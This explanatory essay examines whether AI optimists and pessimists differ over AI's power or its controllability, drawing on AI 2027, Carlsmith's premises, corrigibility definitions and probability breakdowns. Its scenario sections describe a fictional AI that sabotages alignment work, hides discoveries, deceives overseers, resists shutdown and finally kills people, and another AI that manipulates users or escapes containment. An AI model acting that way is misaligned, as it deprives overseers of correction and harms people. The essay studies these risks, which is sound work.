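# Why AI optimists and pessimists disagree: power or controllability?

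## The shared belief in powerful AI and the two forecasts drawn from it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) range from an age of abundance to human extinction. Some of the disagreement is about the technology, which some forecasters expect to improve slowly or stall. But many people at both extremes expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and think it may arrive within years. They share the belief, here called the power premise, that AI will become capable enough to determine what happens to humanity. Among people who accept this premise, optimists expect a very good outcome, and pessimists expect catastrophe unless the course of development changes.

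Optimists and pessimists both expect powerful AI, and the usual explanation for their opposite forecasts is that they disagree about controllability, the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, whatever its abilities. If people can steer a superintelligence, they can use its power to cure diseases and end poverty, but if they cannot, that power makes it impossible to stop. There are rival explanations. The two sides may want different futures. Even an AI that obeys its owners perfectly may do terrible harm on their behalf. And some people may be calm only because they doubt that AI will become so powerful. Adherents of the "normal technology" view, for example, expect AI to spread slowly and stay within human institutions.

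The link between power and control goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence before this proviso, leaving only the optimistic claim. The proviso has people learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would need its cooperation before they had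 the means to secure it.

### How developers train a language model

Engineers can't simply switch on docility because of how they build these systems. A language model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run a large part of the internet's text through the network and have it predict each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, a process called gradient descent computes how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Many repetitions produce a model that contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate almost any author.

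Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning also works without human judges on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to success.

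At every stage, developers reward conduct rather than write in a goal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can therefore train a model on a document of goals and rules but cannot look inside the model to confirm that it has adopted them. An honest model may earn the same marks as one that has learned to look honest to its graders. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend, and whether people can do this reliably for a superintelligence is an open question.

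### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' public statements by what the experts expect AI to do.

Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* think that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on the quality of the systems a developer already has, so even a small lead keeps widening. In their view, the leader then uses its systems to develop defences that undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, and coordinated swarms of drones. At some point it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and keep them disarmed.

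Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* expect a similar acceleration but think humanity will lose control of the resulting superintelligence. They argue that almost any goal it might pursue would require energy, materials and computing hardware, so it would eventually take the resources people need to live. The *replacement doctrine* is more loosely defined. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human work while states, markets and the human species continue to exist.

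Amadori and colleagues take a position close to the pure control thesis. They find that the dominance and extinction doctrines share largely the same view of the pace and extent of AI development, but differ on whether the operators will be able to keep control. They write that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term accept that nobody could control one built before the alignment problem was solved. The remaining dispute is whether a robust solution will be ready in time.

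The taxonomy's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company whose founders share that alarm. They chose and interpreted the statements themselves and did not count how many experts hold each view. More importantly, dominance is different from abundance. Amadori and colleagues warn that a state which wins the race might fall to a "snap coup" by whoever commands the system, so a person can be confident about control and still expect a grim outcome. The best-known forecasts of abundance, essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, appear under the replacement doctrine because they describe cures and mass automation within a recognisable political order, yet both men predict dramatic progress within a few years. The taxonomy supports the claim that control divides two groups who accept the power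 premise, but those groups do not correspond neatly to optimists and pessimists.

The same difficulty affects the figures that people quote as their "p(doom)". The term is half-joking shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Amadori and colleagues use it more narrowly, for extinction through loss of control of superintelligence, and reproduce estimates from a list on Wikipedia:

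- Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): above 95%
- Dan Hendrycks, who drafted an AI safety bill in California: 80% in 2023, up from 20% in 2021
- Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, and Paul Christiano, co-inventor of training from human feedback: 50% each
- Dario Amodei: 10–25%
- Yann LeCun, winner of the Turing Award: 0%

These numbers measure different beliefs. Amodei's range includes deliberate misuse, which can happen even with a perfectly controllable system. Amadori and colleagues treat LeCun as a clear case of their classification and cite him as expecting slower progress, so his estimate of zero is little evidence of how he would rate the chances of controlling a superintelligence if someone built one.

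### One path, two endings

*AI 2027* describes different outcomes from the same powerful AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors give a month-by-month account of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its models to speed up its own research. They measure the speed-up with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work yields the algorithmic progress that would have taken a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, when the models code better than any human, and 10 by June. It reaches about 50 in September, when 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are at work, each better at AI research than any person.

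Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and the part meant to instil honesty worked only where graders could check the answers. It ends up with a drive to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. The evidence for this is only suggestive. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been putting effort into sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover. After a whistleblower leaks a memo, the government and the company form a joint oversight committee. In October 2027 the committee has to decide what to do, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

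The two endings diverge here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and some quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. By 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty is over, and the United States and China have made peace through a jointly designed AI, which has inherited the misaligned goals of the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

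In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 to slow down. Engineers cut the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. They question isolated copies about their research, catch them lying when their answers contradict each other, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but its overseers would see it plotting. It is safer but slower, accelerating research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The team uses it to develop a better training method, which produces an aligned Safer-2. Safer-2 helps oversee Safer-3, which designs a superintelligent Safer-4. Poverty ends, disease declines, and people settle the solar system.

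Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 on one path and in April 2028 on the other, a delay that makes little difference to how powerful it is. A citizen of 2029 could hardly tell the two worlds apart, and in the race ending most people believe that someone has solved alignment. Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, closely fits the point where the paths split. Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of models like itself, which is exactly what its makers need to know, and it hides the discovery from them.

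But the fork involves more than controllability. Agent-4 is equally misaligned in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether ten people act on an ambiguous warning and then on whether a few months of research succeed. Someone could be hopeful about this story because alignment looks tractable to them or because they think committees tend to stop in time, and those are separate beliefs.

The point where *AI 2027* splits into two endings was an authorial choice, which limits the scenario's value as evidence. The team wrote the race ending first, as the course it found most plausible, and then wrote a more hopeful slowdown ending from roughly the same premises. The team concedes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. A reviewer in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown depends on "wildly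 optimistic miracles". Even in the slowdown ending, a small committee of officials and executives commands the AIs and may never give up that power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the team's later work, describe the scenario's outcomes as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### What the scenario's authors have revised

The authors have mostly changed their dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median had moved to 2028, although the authors still considered 2027 the single most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which the authors now run, reports that Kokotajlo's median for human-level general AI then moved to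 the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026.

The forecasts then began moving earlier. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August 2026, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and shortened its forecasts slightly again.

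One of their simpler models uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in the spring of 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. It relies partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the evaluation group METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its own result was too low.

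The authors also record failed predictions, including a Chinese national AI programme that has not appeared. They now say their dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they do not want. Their recommended course, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence to 2040 while researchers solve alignment. Larsen told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that the transition should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one. The authors have kept the premise that AI will be powerful through all these revisions.

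### An inch apart

Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to both camps, saw the same similarity in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an article for Truthdig published soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in 2023. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement founded in 2022 that favours the fastest possible technological growth, including in AI. Its main opponents are longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future and want to slow AI down. On an imaginary five-foot-square map of ideologies, Torres places the two about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Accelerationists and longtermists both want civilisation to spread through space, harness the energy of whole galaxies and carry consciousness with it, in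 digital form if necessary.

Torres considers estimates of existential risk the most significant difference between the two camps. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at zero or close to it. Many longtermists think a human-level AI built before anyone solves alignment would kill everyone by default. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the explicit mission of accelerating towards AI, and he later turned against that goal while keeping much of the outlook behind it. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the 2023 crisis, calls himself a doomer about human-level AI and an accelerationist about practically everything else. Both men combine a general enthusiasm for technology with alarm about AI, so different visions of the future cannot fully explain the disagreement.

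Still, someone can estimate the risk as near zero without believing that people can control AI. Torres reports that accelerationists rely on competition, expecting that if a thousand AIs are held by many different parties, the good ones will check a dangerous one. Such a balance of power between systems could hold even if nobody could reliably correct any one of them. Verdon and a co-author also profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Torres replies that prominent longtermists are just as willing to see posthuman successors replace humanity, provided the successors are conscious. If so, the two camps are closer in their values than Verdon supposes. But one forecaster might also count a world without humans as a catastrophe while another counts it as a success, and their risk estimates would then differ even if they agreed completely about what people can control.

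## What it means for AI to be controllable

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning. The system must show the controller enough of its state for the controller to act on, and it must accept the controller's instructions and change its state accordingly. For example, a robot is not controllable if its operator can't tell what it is doing, or if it keeps running after the operator presses the stop button.

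Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a controllable system as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that stays useful when nobody is intervening. Without the last requirement, a machine that does nothing would count as controllable.

Neither definition requires the system's goals to be good. Both allow partial control, since people may be able to stop a system within a second or within a week, and to correct most of its faults or only a few.

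### Alignment, obedience, corrigibility and containment

An AI can serve someone's interests without being under their control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate this with a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some people value the conversations and others don't. The person can ask the chatbot to shut down, but the chatbot can influence that request by steering the conversation. One version of the chatbot leaves the person's decision alone and obeys it. Another manipulates the person, works out what they really value, and then does the reverse of what they asked. The manipulative chatbot always shuts down when that is better for the person, so it is aligned about shutdown even though it disobeys.

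Carey and Everitt test who is in control by imagining that the person's wishes change. If the person came to care only about being obeyed, the obedient chatbot would still serve them. The manipulative one would score −1 under the person's new values, while switching it off would score 0.

Obedience isn't enough either, because a system that shuts down whenever someone asks might deceive people so that they never ask, or make them too dependent on it to ask. Carey and Everitt therefore add two requirements. The human must be *vigilant*, which means asking for shutdown whenever stopping the system has a higher expected value than letting it continue. The system must be *cautious*, which means that shutting it down has an expected value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

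Let U be the value of the outcome to the human and U_off its value if the system shuts down. Vigilance and obedience ensure that the system stops whenever stopping is better, so E[U] ≥ E[U_off]. Caution means that E[U_off] ≥ 0. Therefore E[U] ≥ 0, so a system that meets all three requirements does no harm in expectation, whatever its internal goals.

The proof is short because the requirements are demanding. Carey and Everitt show that none of three earlier algorithms for human control meets these requirements in general. Their own algorithm does, but it needs the human's true values as an input, and anyone who could supply those could instead build a system that pursues them.

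*Corrigibility* is a broader disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for it in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

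A controllable AI can still refuse an order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction in the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriately authorised people who act as a check on AI, for instance when they tell it to stop, but says this does not mean "blind obedience".

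People also disagree about how corrigible an AI needs to be. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, for existential risk, it matters only whether a system will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. A system that resists interruption halfway through a list of maths problems might still shut down in that case, because a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals it could have.

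*Containment* means limiting what a system can do, for example by running it in a sealed environment or fitting tripwires that shut it down. This works only while the system is too weak to get out, so people who accept the power premise can't rely on it for long. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle, in which a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. It might do so because it values accepting them, but then someone must already have solved that part of the alignment problem. Its architecture might make escape impossible however clever it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. If it is too weak to escape, it lacks the abilities that caused the worry. It might also conclude that human trust is worth keeping, though this may be only another way of being aligned. So although alignment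 and control are different properties, people may be unable to control a superintelligence without first aligning it to some extent.

### Four ways to stop a car

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can fully control a superintelligence. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

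- Under **explicit control**, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under **implicit control**, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Under **aligned control**, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls over at the next rest stop.
- Under **delegated control**, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

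Explicit control gives the passenger's orders the most authority, but it offers no protection against careless or malicious ones. Implicit control avoids the pile-up but adds a delay the passenger didn't ask for. Aligned control may serve the passenger better than following their words would if it guesses correctly what they want, but a wrong guess could send a passenger who has smelled smoke to a rest stop. Delegated control could produce the best results of all if the system is wise and kind, but the passenger no longer decides anything.

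A mathematical result supports some departure from literal obedience. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a system that acts on the person's underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows their literal instructions.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can trade safety for control, or control for safety, but can't have both with certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox: the order "Disobey!", which a system violates whether it obeys or not. The paradox is sound, but we learn little about AI from it, because a soldier can't obey that order either and armies still function. He argues against delegated control by claiming that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. But a doctor who wants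 exactly what her patient wants is still useful, because she knows more medicine.

Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on a very high standard for control. He writes that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is possible. He is probably right that nobody will achieve perfect control, but someone can accept that and still think the remaining risk is small.

The car example also ends before the passenger can object. Suppose the passenger at the rest stop says they wanted the shoulder of the road. If the car accepts the correction, the passenger is still in control, even though the car guessed wrong. If the car insists on going to the gym despite the passenger's protests, it is out of control, however good its reasons.

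### A benevolent ruler, a tyrant's servant and a power grid

A benevolent AI that nobody can stop is aligned but not controllable. *Alignment is confinement*, a 2025 essay on the blog Interfluidity, imagines life under such an AI and compares the humans to pets. Many scientific discoveries can be used to kill, so a system devoted to human welfare might hide what it learns and deceive people to keep them from making the same discoveries. If it also understood that people want to feel free, it would let them think they were in charge, as a parent loses games to a child on purpose.

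They have lost control by every definition above. But Yampolskiy notes that losing control is not necessarily an existential risk. Whether this world is a catastrophe depends on whether humanity's prospects include running its own affairs.

An obedient AI owned by a tyrant can meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions, because the specification does not specify who is in charge. Yet the tyrant's subjects can't stop the AI, so calling it controllable means little without saying who can control it. Carey and Everitt define a system as controllable only relative to a particular human. They also accept that designers may have to reduce users' control to block harmful requests.

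Corrigibility may not rule out control by a tyrant either. It requires an AI to defer to legitimate authority, but engineers can't determine whose authority is legitimate by examining the system, because that is a political question. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity network and would shut down the moment anyone pressed the button. Nobody presses it, because a blackout would do more harm than almost anything the system is doing wrong. The AI is obedient, but it fails Carey and Everitt's requirement of caution. ISO/IEC calls this problem the *cost of control*, which covers the resources an intervention uses and its side effects. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, that people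 may drift into such dependence on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". This can happen even if the machines never resist. Carey and Everitt suggest that a proper shutdown should responsibly return control to the user, which for a power network means keeping engineers who can run it without the AI.

### Four claims in one sentence

When people say that AI can be controlled, they may mean any of these claims:

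1. People can steer today's models.
2. People could in principle control a superintelligence.
3. Researchers will find out how before someone builds one.
4. Everyone who builds a superintelligence will use the method.

A person can accept any of these and deny the next. Yampolskiy treats assistants such as Siri as under explicit control, and considers a tic-tac-toe program fully controllable because engineers can verify its code. But he denies that anyone could fully control a superintelligence, even in principle.

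Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, thinks the problem is solvable in principle. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving it if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing. But he doubts they will solve it in time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he explains that by calling alignment difficult he means difficult in practice, with the techniques people have.

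Even a control method found in time may go unused. Yampolskiy describes a "global" control problem, which covers every advanced AI anyone builds, on the grounds that a single uncontrolled one could be a threat. If a developer released a superintelligence with a proof that it was safe, someone else could still distribute a copy with the safety features removed, or build a system that never had any. Commercial and military rivalry adds to the problem. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI.

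One can also reject the claim about today's models and still think control is achievable. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that developers struggle to control even current systems because they don't understand the results of training well. But MIRI presents this as a limit of current techniques and leaves open that scientific breakthroughs could overcome it.

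An optimist whose hopes depend entirely on control needs a method of control to be possible in principle, discovered in time and used by everyone. Suppose one person gives each of these steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If another person agrees about everything else but gives researchers a 20% chance of finding the method in time, the total drops to about 16%. These two people would sound like members of opposite camps, but they disagree on only one question. The claim about today's models is not part of this calculation, although it may be evidence about the three steps.

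### How hard alignment might be

The chance of finding a method in time depends on how much work remains. Anthropic describes three scenarios along a spectrum of how hard it could be to make advanced AI safe, from very easy to impossible. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control or dictate values to a system much more capable than themselves, so they must not build it.

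Anthropic's plan depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, its safety work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate case, it looks for ways to train powerful systems safely, and shares those methods. If alignment is practically impossible, it gathers evidence of that and warns others. It is hard to tell which scenario is real, because the worst may look like the best until very powerful systems exist.

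Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, turned the spectrum into a widely shared graph with five levels of difficulty: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. Engineers improved the steam engine for over a century by building engines and fixing what went wrong, without a proper theory of heat. The Apollo programme took an enormous effort, but the basic physics of reaching the Moon was already known. Computer scientists have worked for more than fifty years without settling P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

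The comparisons can refer to the amount of effort or to the kind of work. A problem might take no more hours than the steam engine did and still not be solvable by trial and error, if the first serious failure is fatal. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the second meaning. In its steam-engine scenario, AI advances slowly enough for researchers to test their methods on weaker systems, and the results carry over reasonably well to stronger ones. The essay argues that humanity could fail even then, if governments and developers don't take the risk of extinction seriously.

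Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, used Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would rate it at the steam-engine level or below and expect success. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because researchers have not yet had to supervise systems whose work they can't check. He is more sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. He spreads his probability across the scale, so new evidence could change his estimate a lot without proving him wrong.

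Forecasts depend on how much time is left as well as on how hard alignment is. Two people who both think of alignment as an Apollo-sized problem will expect different outcomes if one expects superintelligence in three years and the other in thirty. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) considers both factors. It guesses that researchers have done about 10–20% of the work and are not on track to finish before it expects superintelligence to arrive. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

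## How to tell which belief divides optimists from pessimists

To explain why an optimist's and a pessimist's forecasts differ, a belief has to be a crux, meaning that changing it would change a person's conclusion. The two can disagree about how hard alignment is without that being why their forecasts differ. If both would keep their forecasts after learning whether today's chatbots are honest, then the honesty of chatbots isn't a crux for either. Forecasting researchers look for cruxes by asking people how much their forecast would change if they knew the answer to a narrower question. One can do something similar on paper by splitting a forecast into parts.

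Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse the case for existential risk as an argument with two premises. One concerns whether AI will become extremely powerful, and the other whether it will destroy humanity if it does. Splitting the second premise again, according to whether people keep control, gives a formula with four quantities:

P(catastrophe) = p × [u × a + (1 − u) × b]

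- **p** is the chance that the power premise proves correct and AI gains overwhelming power.
- **u** is the chance that people lose control of it, given that power.
- **a** is the chance of an existential catastrophe if they lose control.
- **b** is the chance of an existential catastrophe if they keep it.

The formula simplifies by leaving out disasters from weaker AI and treating control as all or nothing, but it shows when control matters. If u rises by some amount, the total rises by that amount times p × (a − b). Someone who thinks a world of uncontrolled AI is about as safe as one of controlled AI would set a and b nearly equal, so no news about alignment research would change their forecast much.

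### An invented optimist and an invented pessimist

Suppose two people both put p at 0.9. The optimist puts the chance of losing control at 0.02 (u), the chance of catastrophe if control is lost at 0.5 (a), and the chance of catastrophe if control holds at 0.01 (b). The pessimist has u = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. All these numbers are invented. The optimist's overall chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01), or 1.8%, and the pessimist's is 67%. We can find out which belief divides them by giving each person one of the other's beliefs at a time.

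| Change | Optimist's forecast | Pessimist's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 67% |
| Takes the other's u | 36% | 10% |
| Takes the other's a | 2.5% | 38% |
| Takes the other's b | 9.7% | 65% |

The chance of losing control is the biggest crux for both the optimist and the pessimist. How bad that loss would be is a crux only for the pessimist, because the optimist doesn't expect it to happen. So a debate about whether a runaway AI would kill everyone might make the pessimist much less worried, but it would hardly change the optimist's forecast, whoever won.

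Control matters most here because the example gives the two people very different values of u. With other numbers, a different belief would matter most. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance of losing control and a 5% chance of catastrophe if people keep control. If one expects uncontrolled AI to be mostly harmless (a = 0.05) and the other expects it to be lethal (a = 0.9), their forecasts are 4.5% and 43%, even though they agree about control. Or suppose both think control will probably hold (u = 0.05) and that losing it would be terrible (a = 0.9), but one trusts the people in charge (b = 0.01) and the other doesn't (b = 0.5). Their forecasts are 4.9% and 47%. Someone who gives AI only a 2% chance of gaining overwhelming power, but shares all the pessimist's other beliefs, forecasts 1.5%.

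### Who relies on which quantity

Each of these cases has adherents. Yudkowsky's forecast depends heavily on u. People who hold the dominance doctrine assign a low value to u but may assign a high one to b if they fear a sudden coup. The scientist Michael Nielsen also worries about b, because he thinks even obedient AI could give people knowledge that leads to catastrophe.

Accelerationists who expect competing AIs to check each other rely on a low *a*. Others lower *a* by not counting the replacement of humans by AI as a catastrophe. Still others assign a low *a* because they believe very intelligent systems converge on good goals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers this belief in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and finds it a poor reason for hope. He points out that if engineers build an AI to lose at chess, making it smarter won't lead it to see that winning is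 objectively right.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner expect AI to take over the world's main decisions in good futures and bad ones alike. In their best scenario, "cornucopia", a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for human benefit. People can't interfere with it after the takeover, so they depend on its goals being the right ones. With u close to 1, the formula shrinks to roughly p × a, and whether the result is abundance or extinction depends almost entirely on a, the alignment term. Someone who hopes for cornucopia is an optimist who doesn't believe that people will stay in control.

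### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and in it he put numbers on a more detailed argument. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He estimates the chance that each premise comes true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones do:

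1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%. Planning seems useful for many tasks, though collections of specialised tools might do instead.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
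5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%. A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so people may well recover from the damage and correct the problem.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Premise 3 concerns alignment. Carlsmith expects a system that would never seek power under any circumstances to be very hard to build. But developers may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thinks selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. If a reader finds this too hopeful and raises the premise's probability from 40% to 90%, the total rises from 5% to 11.6%. Lowering it to 5% reduces the total to 0.6%.

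Changing the timing premise instead gives 7.9% for a reader who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070, and 0.8% for one who gives them a 10% chance. So doubt about timing can make someone as calm as confidence in alignment can. But going from 65% to complete certainty about the technology adds less than three percentage points. The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collect put the arrival of AI able to do all economically valuable work between 2027 and 2047, well before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, so many readers will already be near the top of this range.

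Changing only the alignment premise also understates how much depends on control, because premises 4 and 5 are about whether people prevent failures in deployed systems and correct the ones that happen. In the four-part formula, premises 1 and 2 correspond roughly to p (52%), premises 3 to 5 to u (10%), and premise 6 to a (95%). Setting premises 3, 4 and 5 to 90% each, while keeping Carlsmith's other numbers, raises the total to 36%. Setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% instead raises it to only 10%. On these figures, doubting that AI will be powerful is enough to explain why a person is calm, but explaining why a person is alarmed takes more than a belief in AI's power.

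Carlsmith's argument leaves out b because he deliberately excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people. His method therefore cannot show when two readers differ mainly over what people would do with obedient AI.

Carlsmith's numbers are also uncertain, as he acknowledges. When he uses low or high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying many premises together may also push the result down. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that his own probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, though he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain of conditions might have biased him, and Carlsmith was sympathetic. Another commenter noted that if people feel obliged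 to give every premise at least a 1% chance of being false, adding ten irrelevant premises will cut any estimate by about a tenth.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was already used to the original numbers. The exercise is more useful for finding where two people differ than for getting the overall probability right, since a bias that lowers everyone's product by the same factor wouldn't change which premise they disagree about most.

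### When greater power makes control harder

Swapping one quantity at a time makes sense only if a person could change their mind about p without changing u. There are good reasons to doubt this. A more capable system is better at evading its overseers. The speed of progress matters too. Carlsmith expects that if AI improves gradually, people will see failures of increasing severity, such as systems stealing money or manipulating people, and will respond with recalls, laws and better methods. If AI systems speed up their own development, people have less time to learn from each failure and must do so amid greater social upheaval. A lead of a few months also becomes a bigger advantage, including for an AI that is seeking power.

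This can mislead anyone looking for the crux. Two more invented people, for example, agree that AI has a 90% chance of gaining overwhelming power. They also agree that people would have a 10% chance of losing control if AI slowly became somewhat better than the best humans, and an 80% chance if it became vastly better within months. But the first person gives the slow course a 90% chance, and the second gives that chance to the fast one. The first person's u is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and the second person's is 0.73. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05 for both, the first forecasts an 18% chance of catastrophe and the second a 60% chance.

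These two agree exactly about how controllability depends on power, but disagree about how much power is coming and how fast. An interviewer who asked only for p and u would wrongly conclude that they disagree about controllability and agree about power. The interviewer needs to fix the scenario first, by asking how likely people are to lose control if superintelligence arrives one year after AI matches human researchers, and how likely if it takes twenty years. If two people still give different answers to both questions, they disagree about controllability.

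More capable AI could also lower u by helping people find vulnerabilities, check other systems' work and do alignment research. Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about whether u rises with ability, and not every disagreement between them fits neatly under either "power" or "control."

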